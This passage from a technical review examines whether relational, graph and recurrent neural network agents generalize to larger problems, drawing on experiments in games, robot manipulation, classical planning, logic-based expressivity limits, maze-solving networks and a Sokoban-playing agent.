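| Find and Defeat Zerglings | 62 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 303 | 295 |
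| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 736 | 602 |
| Collect Minerals and Gas | 4,906 | 5,055 |
| Build Marines | 123 | 120 |

The relational agent scored 22% higher than the control agent on Defeat Zerglings and Banelings, but the two agents' scores were within 5% of each other on every other game. Zambaldi and colleagues write that the relational agent did at least as well as the control on all seven games, although in their own results the control scored higher on Collect Minerals and Gas.

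These are scores on the games the agents trained on. To test generalization, Zambaldi and colleagues gave agents that had learned to collect minerals with two marines other numbers of marines, up to ten. The best relational agent generalized better than the control, but results varied widely between training runs, and the advantage shrank with larger networks. The two agents had nearly equal training scores on this game, 196 and 187, so the comparison is better matched than the one in Box-World, but its result is much less conclusive.

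### Cubes that collide and cubes that don't

In the robot-arm experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the fully connected control also started at a disadvantage. It never learned to push three cubes, so its failure with more cubes is not evidence about generalization. It did learn to flip three switches, but its untrained padding weights hurt its performance with more switches.

Zhou and colleagues also tested new combinations of tasks. They trained one policy on two tasks, pushing two cubes into place and stacking one cube on another, then tested it on pushing a cube into place and stacking the second on top. The bottom cube has to be in position first. The self-attention policy succeeded 60% of the time and the fully connected one 5%. The fully connected policy had averaged a little over 35% on both training tasks, so even if it combined the two skills perfectly, it might succeed only about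 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). Most of the gap between 5% and 60% could therefore come from the fully connected policy's weaker skills on the training tasks.

The comparison between Deep Sets and self-attention is more informative, since both learned the training tasks. Deep Sets doesn't pass information between objects, yet it performed better with new numbers of objects in most of the tests. One reason may be that Zhou and colleagues had switched off collisions between cubes to make training easier, so the cubes hardly affected one another. When they switched collisions on, success rates for all the policies fell by about 15%. Self-attention then often outperformed Deep Sets, which suggests that computing relations between objects helps mainly when the objects interact.

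Zhou and colleagues added a second layer to ρ, the last part of the Deep Sets network, which turns the summed features into an action. The policy then did better with three cubes, the number it trained on, and generalized better to the combined push-and-stack task, but it generalized worse to five or six cubes. Selecting by training score would therefore have favored the network that did worse with more cubes.

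### Equal in training, unequal across a third river

Jiang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. In their LavaCrossing task, an agent has to reach a goal by finding the gaps in rivers of lava. They trained agents on maps with two rivers and tested them on maps with one or three.

Their relational agent treats each square as a node and links squares by spatial relations, such as "directly above", "anywhere to the left" and "in the same row or column". Every relation r has its own weight matrix Wᵣ. In each layer, the new description of square a is

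xₐ′ = σ(W₀xₐ + Σᵣ mean(Wᵣx_b)),

where the mean is over all squares b that stand in relation r to a. With only the eight relations between adjacent squares, this is essentially an ordinary convolution. The long-distance relations let information cross the map in one step. A second relational agent, a Neural Logic Machine, used the same relations in a less structured way.

| Agent | Two rivers (training) | One river | Three rivers | Portals |
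|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.040 |
| Neural Logic Machine | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.918 | 0.158 |
| Graph network | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.096 |

All three agents had almost the same return in training. With a third river, the convolutional agent lost 17.5% of its return and the graph network lost 1.7%. Differences in training performance can't explain this gap, so the result supports an effect of architecture, though the test added only one river.

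The last column shows how narrow the effect was. In this test the rivers had no gaps, and agents could cross only by entering a portal on one bank and coming out on the other. Jiang and colleagues linked each portal to its partner in the relational agents' graphs, so the route was present in the input. The agents still lost at least 83% of their return, because having the right connection in the graph doesn't help much if the agent has never learned to use that kind of connection.

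Jiang and colleagues also tested a larger room in Read to Fight Monsters, a game in which the agent must work out from a set of facts which weapon defeats which monster. Their graph network won 86.3% of games in the 6 × 6 room it trained in and 96.6% in a 10 × 10 room. The larger room makes the game easier by giving the agent more space to dodge, so this result isn't strong evidence of size extrapolation.

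It is also unclear which feature of the graph network helped with the third river. The convolutional agent passed its whole map to fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each square. The graph network used only relative positions and took a maximum over all squares. Jiang and colleagues did remove components one at a time, but only on other games, where they measured learning rather than transfer.

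### Similar comparisons on ten video games

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* has a larger set of comparisons, with ten training runs per agent on each of ten ProcGen games. The test levels are new but no larger than those in training. An ordinary attention policy beat a convolutional one on these levels in seven games and lost in three.

Some of these wins may not show better generalization, because attention also scored higher in training. In Leaper, it led by 8.9 to 3.7 on new levels, but it had already led by 9.7 to 4.1 in training. In two games with nearly equal training scores, attention did better on new levels of FruitBot (30.1 to 27.7) but worse on new levels of CoinRun (8.4 to 8.9). The best evidence for attention comes from Dodgeball and Heist, where it scored lower in training but higher on new levels.

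### Does a robot's controller need to know the shape of its body?

If relational networks work because their structure matches the problem's, giving them the wrong structure should make them perform worse. Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2020), in *My Body Is a Cage*, tested this on simulated walking robots. One policy had to control robots with different numbers of limbs, so each limb was a node that produced its own movement. Two earlier systems, NerveNet and Shared Modular Policies, passed messages only between limbs that were physically joined, and their designers credited much of the systems' success to this body-shaped graph.

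Kurin and colleagues replaced the body graph with a star, in which every limb connects to one centre, and with a line. Neither graph reflects the body's structure. Shared Modular Policies did as well with the star as with the real body graph, and worse with the line. NerveNet did about equally well with all three graphs. Kurin and colleagues then built Amorpheus, a transformer in which every limb can attend to every other. It learned faster than both earlier systems and ended with higher scores.

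They suggest that relaying information through many limbs cancels out whatever a network gains from the body graph. In a star, any two limbs are at most two steps apart, while in a line a message may have to cross the whole robot. This fits the other experiments, where attention in Box-World and long-distance relations in LavaCrossing also gave information a short route. Relational networks may owe much of their success to short routes and shared weights, and less to a graph of the right shape.

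But Amorpheus could still infer much of the body's structure, because each limb's description included its type, such as hip or shoulder, and its position relative to the torso. In LavaCrossing, by contrast, the links were the network's only source of information about where things were, and removing the links between adjacent squares hurt the network's performance in almost all of the other games Jiang and colleagues tried. A graph probably matters most when it contains information that the entities' descriptions lack.

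Kurin and colleagues' main results are also about training, with three runs per method. Their only zero-shot test used seven robots with unfamiliar combinations of limbs. Amorpheus had the higher average on five and Shared Modular Policies on two. Amorpheus led by more than twice the combined standard error on three robots, but the differences on the other four were too small to show which method was better. They describe the results as initial.

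Later designers have gone back to using the body graph. *GCNT* (2025) describes information about body shape as crucial for a universal controller and combines graph layers with a transformer. In *PolyMorph* (2026), Oh, Jeon and colleagues trained one policy for robots with two, three and four legs, and it also made robots outside the training set walk. Their transformer prevents attention between unconnected parts by adding −∞ to the score before the softmax. They argue that an unrestricted transformer may need more data because it has to infer the body's structure.

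PolyMorph's success doesn't settle the dispute, because much of that success came from the training procedure. Robots with more joints collect more penalties, so Oh and colleagues divided each penalty by the number of joints or legs that contributed to it. Without this correction, the average return fell from 5.0 to 1.1. PolyMorph also has a limit of 15 joints and separate input and output weights for each position in its list of body parts, so it lacks some of the weight sharing that lets other relational networks accept any number of entities.

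*DexGrasp-Zero* (2026) compares two networks on the same graph, which is shaped like a robot hand. Policies with graph convolutions grasped objects 91.9% of the time with the hands they trained on and 85.5% with unfamiliar hands. Policies with graph attention succeeded 86.8% and 80.6% of the time, respectively. Both kept about 93% of their training success rate, so the advantage of graph convolutions on unfamiliar hands came from learning the task better.

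### From six objects to thirty

Relational policies are still far from handling any number of objects in practice. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) reviewed robot policies that learn the movements themselves, without a planner or ready-made motions, in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*. Published policies of this kind had generalized to about six objects. The best success rate was 75% with six objects and 36% with eight.

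Mattes and colleagues got a robot arm on an overhead frame to place thirty cubes after training with at most nine. They started from a skill that could place one cube and left its weights unchanged. A new policy scores every cube that isn't yet in place and selects the next one to move. The skill then receives only that cube and its goal as input.

A second new policy steers the skill around cubes that are missing from the skill's input. It replaces each number z that the skill receives or outputs with mz + o. When m = 1 and o = 0, nothing changes. When m = 0, the policy replaces z with o. It can then bend the arm's path around a stack, or make the gripper let go on top of another cube, which the original skill never learned to do.

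The second policy chooses m and o by applying one shared network to each neighbouring cube and keeping only the minimum of each score across the cubes. A cube five centimetres away therefore produces the same score in a scene of three cubes as in a scene of thirty. This design is still relational, with a shared function and a summary that does not depend on the cubes' order, but it keeps the skill's input close to its training inputs.

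The comparisons suggest that no single part of this design is enough. A transformer that received all the cubes as entities failed even with numbers of cubes within its training range, including when it learned by copying the original skill. So did a policy with the same local view but no skill to start from. All of them had the same training budget, so more training might have helped. The method depends on a known goal position for every object and a task that the robot can complete one object at a time.

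Problems that don't divide so neatly remain harder. *Vejde* (2025) trained graph-attention policies to imitate good solutions in eight planning domains, such as controlling traffic or running elevators. The policies' average scores on test problems ranged from zero to 0.71, while a conventional planner scored between 0.80 and 1.00 on the same scale. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, attribute the failures in their planning experiments partly to known limits on what graph networks can compute, which more training would not remove.

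Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, had more success with a game in which several pursuers chase an evader through a network of streets. Their pursuers performed well on real street maps that were not used in training, and when the evader could escape through exits, they matched earlier methods that need extra training on each map. Besides the architecture, the method relied on training across many different maps against opponents that are nearly impossible to exploit, and on giving the network the shortest-path distances between locations. Transfer to new maps got worse when Lu and colleagues removed the distances.

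## Which problems can a relational network solve at every size?

A relational network can accept any number of objects and still be unable to solve larger problems, whatever weights it learns. It is limited by how far information travels through it and by which facts about the objects it can compute, and researchers can work out both limits before training. The limits are easiest to calculate in planning problems, where they have predicted many of the successes and failures on larger instances.

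### How far information travels

Suppose an agent stands at a T-junction in a maze, with the goal 12 steps away down either the left corridor or the right. Its network treats each square as a node and passes messages between adjacent squares for 8 rounds. The agent then uses the junction's final representation to choose which way to turn.

After one round, that description depends only on squares up to one step away, and after eight rounds on squares up to eight steps away. Within that distance, the maze with the goal on the left is identical to the maze with the goal on the right, so the junction gets the same description in both. The agent therefore turns the same way in both and is wrong in one. Twelve rounds would be enough here, but not for a goal 13 steps away. A network can't solve mazes of this kind at every size unless it can run for more rounds at test time.

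The limit is looser if the network combines the descriptions of all squares before it chooses. A square halfway along the corridor can receive messages from both ends, so eight rounds can detect a path of up to 16 steps. But the network still can't measure a shortest path longer than eight steps, according to *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022). (GNN stands for graph neural network.) Attention and other long-distance links can carry the goal's location to the junction in one round, but the network still has to trace which corridor leads there.

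### Two triangles or one ring

Some facts are out of reach however many rounds the network runs. Take two buildings with six rooms each. In one, the rooms form a ring. In the other, they form two separate triangles. Every room in both buildings has doors to exactly two others. If all the rooms start with the same vector h, one round of message passing gives every room in either building the new vector

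h′ = MLP(h, h) + MLP(h, h) = 2·MLP(h, h).

The rooms are still all alike, so the same thing happens in every later round. The readout then adds up six copies of the same vector in both cases, so the network gives the same output for a building where every room is reachable and one where half the rooms are cut off. Letting all pairs of rooms exchange messages, with a label for pairs that share a door, doesn't help, because in both buildings each room shares a door with two others and not with the remaining three.

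Labels on individual rooms can break the tie. If the agent's room and the goal's room are marked, and they are opposite each other in the ring but in different triangles in the other building, two rounds are enough to distinguish the buildings. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner also give each object some random initial numbers to break ties, though they note that this adds expressive power only for problems of a fixed size.

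Logic gives a general description of what the network can compute. C2 is first-order logic with two variables and counting. Its formulas combine basic facts using "and", "or", "not", "for all", "there is" and "there are at least n", but they have only two names for objects, x and y. For example, "room x has a door to a blue room" is

∃y [door(x, y) ∧ blue(y)].

A formula can reuse the two names, so it can follow a path of any fixed length. If P₀(x) means that x is the goal, then "a path of k steps leads from x to the goal" is

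Pₖ(x) = ∃y [door(x, y) ∧ Pₖ₋₁(y)].

Each step relates only the current room to the next. A triangle takes three variables, because the formula has to return to the first room after passing through two others:

∃x ∃y ∃z [door(x, y) ∧ door(y, z) ∧ door(z, x)].

C3 is the same logic with three variables. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that a plain message-passing network can compute a logical property of a node exactly when a restricted form of C2 can express it. In the restricted form, each new object must be linked to the current one. Networks that also use a summary of all the nodes in every round can compute every node property that C2 can express.

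### Planning problems that need only two variables

*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) tested whether this theorem predicts which policies a network can learn in classical planning. In classical planning, a state is a list of facts, such as on(A, B) for "block A is on block B", and every action has known conditions and effects. A planning domain, such as stacking blocks, includes problems with any number of objects.

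They first worked out which logical features determine the length of the shortest plan. To clear a block with k others on top of it, a robot arm has to pick up all k blocks and put down all but the last, so the shortest plan takes 2k − 1 steps. "There are k blocks above x" describes a path of length k, so C2 can express it.

They then trained a 30-layer network for each of eleven domains, using small problems that an exact planner had solved. Each network predicted the number of steps remaining, and the policy always moved to the next state with the lowest prediction. In the block domains, training problems had at most 9 objects and test problems had 12 to 17.

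When the networks combined messages with a smooth version of the maximum, their policies solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them in the fewest possible steps. The other six were all in Rovers, the only domain the analysis had found to need C3. In Rovers, several vehicles explore a planet, each with its own map, so even the basic fact "rover r can drive from x to y" involves three objects.

To check this explanation, Ståhlberg and colleagues built a simpler domain in which robot vacuum cleaners must clean one spot. The network solved 20 of 20 problems optimally when the robots shared a map, but only 1 of 20 when each robot had its own. Limiting the version with separate maps to five robots raised the result only to 4 of 20, so the separate maps caused the difficulty, not the number of robots.

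The theory concerns exact answers at every size, so a network can still do well on particular problems beyond the theory's limits. In Rovers, for example, the network found the shortest plan for 20 of 26 problems. The theory doesn't explain why networks that summed their messages solved only 242 of the 306 problems optimally.

### Supplying the missing facts

If a network can't compute a fact, the designer can add it to the input. In their 2022 paper, Ståhlberg and colleagues did this for Logistics, where trucks and airplanes deliver packages within and between cities. The relation "package p is in city c" depends on the location between them:

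∃z [at(p, z) ∧ in-city(z, c)].

This takes three variables. The policy solved 17 of 28 test problems without such relations in the input, and all 28 when four such relations were added. Both results relied on a rule that stopped the agent from revisiting a state. Without the rule, adding the relations raised the number solved only from 0 to 4. On the 17 problems where a conventional planner could find the shortest plan, the policy's plans were 5.6 times as long overall.

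Adding derived facts can also help a network solve more problems. In a domain called Spanner*, an agent walks along a line of locations, collecting spanners to use at the far end. A 10-layer network solved 12 of 36 problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues then added facts stating which locations lie beyond which others. This let the network find the agent's distance from the end in one round by counting the locations ahead, and a two-layer version solved all 36. But a line of 100 locations needs about 10,000 extra facts, and the designer has to know which facts the network is missing.

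### Shortest plans can be the wrong target

Finding the shortest plan for stacking many blocks into given towers is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most researchers believe none exists. Finding some plan is easy: put every block on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up. Ståhlberg and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for training. They compared two conditions on the predicted value V(s) of a state s, where s′ is a possible next state:

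V(s) = 1 + min V(s′)

V(s) ≥ 1 + min V(s′).

Only exact shortest-plan lengths satisfy the first condition in every state. The second requires only that some next state have a value at least one lower. That is enough to reach the goal, because an agent that always moves to the next state with the lowest value lowers the value at every step until it gets there.

On the block problems, networks trained with the second condition solved all 20 test problems, and networks trained with the first solved none. The successful plans were nearly optimal, totaling 440 steps on 13 problems for which the minimum total was 422. Across all eight domains, the second condition solved 243 of 269 problems and the first solved 199, though the first did slightly better in one domain.

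Reinforcement learning methods that estimate values usually train the network to satisfy an equation like the first. An agent can therefore fail on large problems because it is trained to learn exact optimal values, even though its network could express a good policy.

### Networks that relate three objects

The direct way to get the power of C3 is to give every triple of objects its own description, but 50 objects form 125,000 triples. The network in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) describes pairs instead. It can update the description of (a, c) from those of (a, b) and (b, c), which lets it relate three objects. To limit the computation, it does this only if a and b appear together in some known fact, and b and c do too.

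| Domain | Plain network | Network with combined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 50% | 100% |
| Visiting cells, given as coordinates | 25% | 100% |
| Keys and locks in a grid | 45% | 75% |
| Rovers | 45% | 70% |
| Vacuum | 100% | 100% |

These are the shares of larger test problems solved. The two networks tied in Vacuum, but the plain network's plans averaged 215 steps and the new network's averaged 9. Ståhlberg and colleagues conclude that the plain agent moved without clear direction and reached the goal incidentally.

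The second row shows that difficulty depends on how the designer describes the environment. If each cell is an object, "next to" relates two objects, and the plain network solved 82% of the problems. If each cell is a pair of coordinates, a move from (x, y) to (x′, y) involves three objects, and the plain network solved 25%.

### Three classes of planning problem

C2 and C3 describe how many objects a network has to relate at once, but not how many layers it needs. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) calculates both. It defines a network's breadth as the largest number of objects the network describes jointly, so a network that describes pairs has breadth 2. Depth is the number of layers. Breadth corresponds to the number of variables in a logical formula, and depth to how deeply the formula's quantifiers are nested.

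In their analysis, the planner works backwards from the goal. It finds an action that would achieve the goal, then treats each of the action's conditions as a new goal, in a suitable order. For example, to clear block B when A is on top of it, the robot has to lift A. It first clears A, then empties its gripper without putting anything back on A. The width k is the largest number of earlier conditions that the agent has to preserve while working on a later one, so here k = 1.

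If the basic facts involve at most β objects each and the shortest plan has T steps, a network of breadth (k + 1)β and depth proportional to T is enough. In Rovers, k = 0 and basic facts involve up to three objects, so the formula gives breadth 3, which matches the earlier result. Some problems need much less depth, because a simple rule picks the right action and the order of its conditions without a search.

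| What grows with the problem | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither breadth nor depth | Gripper: a robot carries balls between rooms | The robot can move directly between any two rooms |
| Depth only | Blocks World: clear a given block | The network has to work through all the blocks above it |
| Breadth and depth | Sokoban: push boxes through a warehouse | Boxes block one another, and no simple rule gives the order in which to move them |

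The classification assumes that the goal is a single fact. For the first two classes, Mao and colleagues prove that a network of the stated size is sufficient, but they don't prove that every smaller network fails. For example, adding the fact "x is above y" to Blocks World lets a network of constant depth find the top block.

They also tested the predictions on two tasks. In Assembly, the agent has to select an object that matches a second, which matches a third, so finding the first takes two steps of reasoning. Their version of Logistics has no airplanes and mostly requires finding a route between cities. They trained on problems with at most about ten objects and measured the success rate on larger ones.

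| Task | Network | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 1 layer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Assembly | 2 layers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistics | 3 layers | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Logistics | n/5 + 1 layers for n cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Logistics comparison avoids the main weakness of the Box-World comparison, where the control agent was already behind in training. With ten cities, both Logistics networks have three layers and solve every problem. They differ only on larger maps, where the second network has more layers.

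Mao and colleagues also trained networks to clear a chosen block. Every network always succeeded, because removing blocks at random eventually clears the chosen one. But with 50 blocks, the fixed-depth network took 15.7 steps on average, while one whose depth grew took 3.5.

### Matching the network to the solution

Two networks that can express the same solution may not be equally likely to learn it. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) point out that for every graph network there is a fully connected network that can compute the same functions. Any advantage of the graph network must therefore come from learning. They explain this advantage by algorithmic alignment, meaning how closely a network's structure matches the steps of an algorithm that solves the task.

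The Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths is their main example. It repeatedly updates the estimated distance d from a starting point to every node u:

dₖ(u) = min over v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + cost(v, u)].

A graph network already loops over the neighbours v and repeats the update in every round, so its small shared network has to learn only the step inside the loop, whereas a fully connected network has to learn the loop as well.

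The formal definition treats a network as n modules, such as its shared MLPs. Suppose that the network would carry out the algorithm if its modules computed the functions f₁, …, fₙ. Let C(fᵢ) be the number of examples that module i needs to learn fᵢ to within an error ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The network aligns with the algorithm at level M if

n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ) ≤ M.

M is small when there are few modules and each is easy to learn. For example, to add up the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, a graph network can learn the squared difference once and reuse it for every pair. Xu and colleagues' bound on the number of training examples needed is larger for a fully connected network by a factor of order ℓ².

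The experiments compared networks that all fitted the training data perfectly. Given a set of objects with numerical values, Deep Sets could find the largest difference between any two values, but a fully connected network couldn't. A graph network could identify the two objects farthest apart, while Deep Sets failed. Finding the shortest path required a graph network with several rounds of message passing. Graph networks failed to decide whether any subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero, but a network designed around exhaustive search succeeded.

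The theorem linking alignment to learning doesn't cover size extrapolation, because it assumes test problems come from the same distribution as training problems. It also assumes that the modules learn one after another, with correct intermediate answers as labels. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the result as holding in a simplified setting.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu and colleagues argue that alignment helps outside the training range when pooling supplies the algorithm's non-linear step. In Bellman-Ford, that step is the minimum. If pooling takes the minimum, the learned part only has to add a distance and a cost, so a network that has learned to add distances up to 10 can also add 50 and 3. If pooling is a sum, the learned part also has to compute the minimum. This may be why maximum pooling, which can compute a minimum once the signs are reversed, beat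 summing in the 2021 planning experiments. The proofs assume extremely wide networks and varied training data.

Alignment has been less useful in practice than this argument suggests. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) observes that, despite the match between graph networks and algorithms like Bellman-Ford, researchers have needed separate projects to teach networks different classes of algorithm.

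### Solutions that training doesn't find

The results on reach and logic show which solutions a network can express, but not which one training will find. In the 2024 planning experiments, training sometimes failed to find a solution that the network could express. An Edge Transformer, which uses attention over pairs of objects, has the expressive power of C3 but solved none of the 20 Logistics problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that the cause is its softmax, whose outputs change with the number of objects. A network that combined all possible pairs solved 75%, while the one that combined only pairs from known facts, which is less expressive in theory, solved 100%.

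Extra expressive power can also hurt performance when a task doesn't need it. In Gripper, where C2 is enough, the plain network solved all 18 test problems and the network with combined pairs solved 11. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute this to the large number of messages, which slowed training and may have left it incomplete. A more expressive network may also overfit, since it can represent more wrong rules that fit the training problems. In Spanner*, a network with the derived facts solved 86% of problems when it had five layers and 100% when it had two. Ståhlberg and colleagues think the two-layer network probably did better because it overfit less.

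Even perfect test results don't establish that a policy works at every size. Bonet and Geffner (2025) explain in *Learning General Policies From Examples* that symbolic planning methods, which learn explicit rules over logical features, can sometimes prove that a policy does. One of their policies clears a block with two rules. The gripper picks up a block from above the target when it is empty, and when it is holding a block, it puts it down somewhere that isn't above the target. Each pickup reduces the number of blocks above the target and no step increases it, so the policy works for a stack of any height. These methods usually have the same two-variable limit as graph networks, but their rules aren't limited to a fixed distance. A 30-layer network may fail at the same task once the stack is much more than 30 blocks high.

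## Can an agent solve larger mazes by computing for longer?

A recurrent network repeats one block of layers, so its depth isn't fixed. Its designer can raise the number of repetitions after training, which gives a larger problem more computation without adding weights. This sometimes works well. One network that trained only on 9 × 9 mazes solved every 99 × 99 maze in a test. But the same network failed on 28% of 9 × 9 mazes when the start could be anywhere instead of only at a dead end. Some other networks do worse if they run for too long.

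Most of this evidence comes from networks that draw the solution to a maze rather than agents that move through one. The best evidence about agents comes from one that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban.

### Repeating the same layers

Let d be the image of a maze and u_j the network's internal state after j iterations. A weight-tied recurrent network computes

u_j = T(u_{j−1}, d) for j = 1, …, K,

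where the block T has the same weights at every iteration. A few more layers then turn the last state, u_K, into a picture of the path.

T receives the maze again at every iteration, which is known as input injection or recall. Without it, applying T repeatedly can erase information about the input from the state. For example, the state could be a single number that starts at the input d. If each iteration only halves the state (u_j = 0.5u_{j−1}), it approaches 0 for any d. If each iteration also adds d (u_j = 0.5u_{j−1} + d), the state approaches 2d, so it still depends on the input.

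Repeating a block of layers can work as well as adding new layers. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared the two using effective depth, which counts every layer the data passes through, including repeats. A network with four ordinary layers and a one-layer block that runs three times has an effective depth of 7. On mazes, recurrent networks, which repeat a block, did almost exactly as well as ordinary networks of the same depth, at effective depths from 8 to 44. At any given depth, accuracy was highest on 9 × 9 mazes, lower on 11 × 11 and lowest on 13 × 13.

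If T carries out one step of a procedure that works at any size, a larger maze only needs more steps. But training tests the answer only at the iteration counts used in training, so T may do something entirely different when it runs for thousands more iterations.

### From 9 × 9 to 99 × 99

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested two networks that other researchers had trained. One of them, DT-Net (Bansal and colleagues, 2022), is a recurrent network of the kind just described. Its training ran the block for a random number of iterations, then for a further random number, and adjusted the weights only for the progress made in the second set. This encourages T to improve on whatever state it receives.

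PI-Net, which Anil and colleagues built in the same year, is an equilibrium network, also called an implicit network. Its output comes from a fixed point, a state u* that T leaves unchanged:

u* = T(u*, d).

A numerical solver searches for this state, so the designer doesn't have to fix the number of iterations. Both networks have 0.78 million weights and learned from the same 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9. These mazes had no loops, so only one path led from the start to the end. The start was always at a dead end.

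Knutson and colleagues gave each network 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99, and counted an answer as correct only if it was a shortest valid path. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all of them, including mazes with 121 times the area of any in training. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but got worse beyond 59 × 59. Its results after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations were identical, so running it for longer would probably not have helped. PI-Net also failed every 49 × 49 maze when its solver could store only 40 states, the limit Anil and colleagues appear to have used, so Knutson and colleagues had to raise the limit to 1,000.

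Changes other than size caused failures even on 9 × 9 mazes. When the start could be at any position, including ones with several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Accuracy was lower when the start had more open neighbours. The failure rate was about the same on larger mazes, and extra iterations didn't reduce it.

Loops in the mazes reduced accuracy more, causing a steep drop. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not change the result, because the network had already finished computing and reached the wrong answer.

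### Filling in the dead ends

DT-Net's mistakes suggest that it had learned something like dead-end filling, a simple method for solving mazes. When a maze had loops, DT-Net usually drew the loops as well as the path, and dead-end filling makes the same mistake.

Dead-end filling works by elimination:

1. Find every open square that has only one open neighbour, leaving out the start and the end.
2. Fill these squares in, as if they were walls.
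3. Repeat until there are none left.

In a maze without loops, dead-end filling eventually removes every side branch and leaves only the path. In each round, a square's update depends only on that square and its neighbours, which suits a convolutional block. Longer side branches take more rounds, so the method works on such mazes of any size if it runs for long enough. But every square in a loop has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling never removes the loop.

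Knutson and colleagues ran the method on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. DT-Net's output exactly matched the method's on 98.8% of them, including mazes where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. PI-Net's output usually looked similar but had pieces missing, so its rate of exact matches was low.

DT-Net stops matching dead-end filling when the start isn't at a dead end. Dead-end filling still solves these mazes, because it fills in the useless branches around the start like any others, but DT-Net often gets them wrong. Many of its errors are at the start or right beside it, though sometimes it misses long stretches of the path. This may be because the start had only one open square next to it in training, and that square was always on the path. A network could mark that square as part of the path without checking where it led, and it would be right in every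 training maze.

Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net only partially learned an algorithm. They suggest that it may have learned the simplest procedure that fits its training mazes. They also suggest that its failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization, because removing dead ends and finding the shortest path gave the same answer throughout training.

### Training on mazes with loops

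To test whether training on mazes with loops would help, Knutson and colleagues retrained DT-Net on 9 × 9 mazes in which they opened each inner wall with a small probability p. They also trained an ordinary network with 30 separate layers and a new equilibrium network called IT-Net.

Setting p to 0.01 was enough to raise accuracy sharply across the whole range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. A 9 × 9 maze has 16 inner walls that could open, each with probability p, so about 15% of the training mazes had at least one loop (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

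But the retrained networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly when trained without loops, and became less reliable on them as p increased. Its answers also no longer resembled those of dead-end filling or any other method Knutson and colleagues could identify. They suspect that training with loops led the network to learn a different kind of algorithm, which it carried out only approximately. Dead-end filling does not fit training data with loops, and a method that handles loops may be harder to learn exactly.

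Larger mazes also contain more loops at the same p. With p = 0.01, a 9 × 9 maze has 0.16 extra openings on average and a 99 × 99 maze has 24, so a network that handles one loop in training must handle many at once in the larger maze.

DT-Net and IT-Net generalized almost equally well overall, despite their different designs and training methods. Knutson and colleagues think this suggests that the variety of the training mazes mattered more than the choice of network. They varied only the loops, so it is still unclear whether more varied starting positions would fix the other failure.

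### A Sokoban agent that takes time to plan

In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target and can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that uses Guez and colleagues' 2019 architecture. Its three recurrent convolutional layers run three times before each move and carry their state over to the next. The agent has no built-in planning method and learned by reinforcement learning on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes.

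The recurrent network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. A non-recurrent network with more than twice as many weights solved 97.9% and 59.4%.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the agent's plan in its internal state. They trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict from that state which way a box would later move off each square. The probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. To test whether the agent uses this information, they edited the state so that the probe gave a different direction. The box then moved in a new direction in 82.5% of cases, counting any of the three alternatives.

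When the agent had to wait six steps before its first move, the extra computation made its plan longer and more accurate, and its success rate rose by 4.7%. The extra time helped most on levels where pushing the first box onto a target too early would block the rest. The success rate fell slightly when the agent waited more than 16 steps.

The agent also gains computing time on its own. Early in a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these circles. Versions of the agent that lost fewer points by waiting than by moving replaced much of the circling with waiting. The agent had therefore learned in training to delay irreversible moves while its plan was still poor.

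### Plans that fade with distance

The agent's recurrent layers can run on a grid of any size, but its final layers accept only 10 × 10 grids. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with a small readout that predicts the next move at every square and pools the predictions. On medium-difficulty levels, the readout's move matched the original layers' move 77.9% of the time. They then tested the agent on a public collection of levels.

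| Level size | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within 10 × 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels the agent solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. It is hard to tell how much of the decline on larger levels is due to size, because these levels may also be harder puzzles, and the agent failed over half of the levels within its usual size.

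Zig-zag levels are a simpler test that isolates the effect of distance. The agent has to push boxes along one winding corridor, which takes many steps but little planning. It solved these levels up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, no matter how long it could compute.

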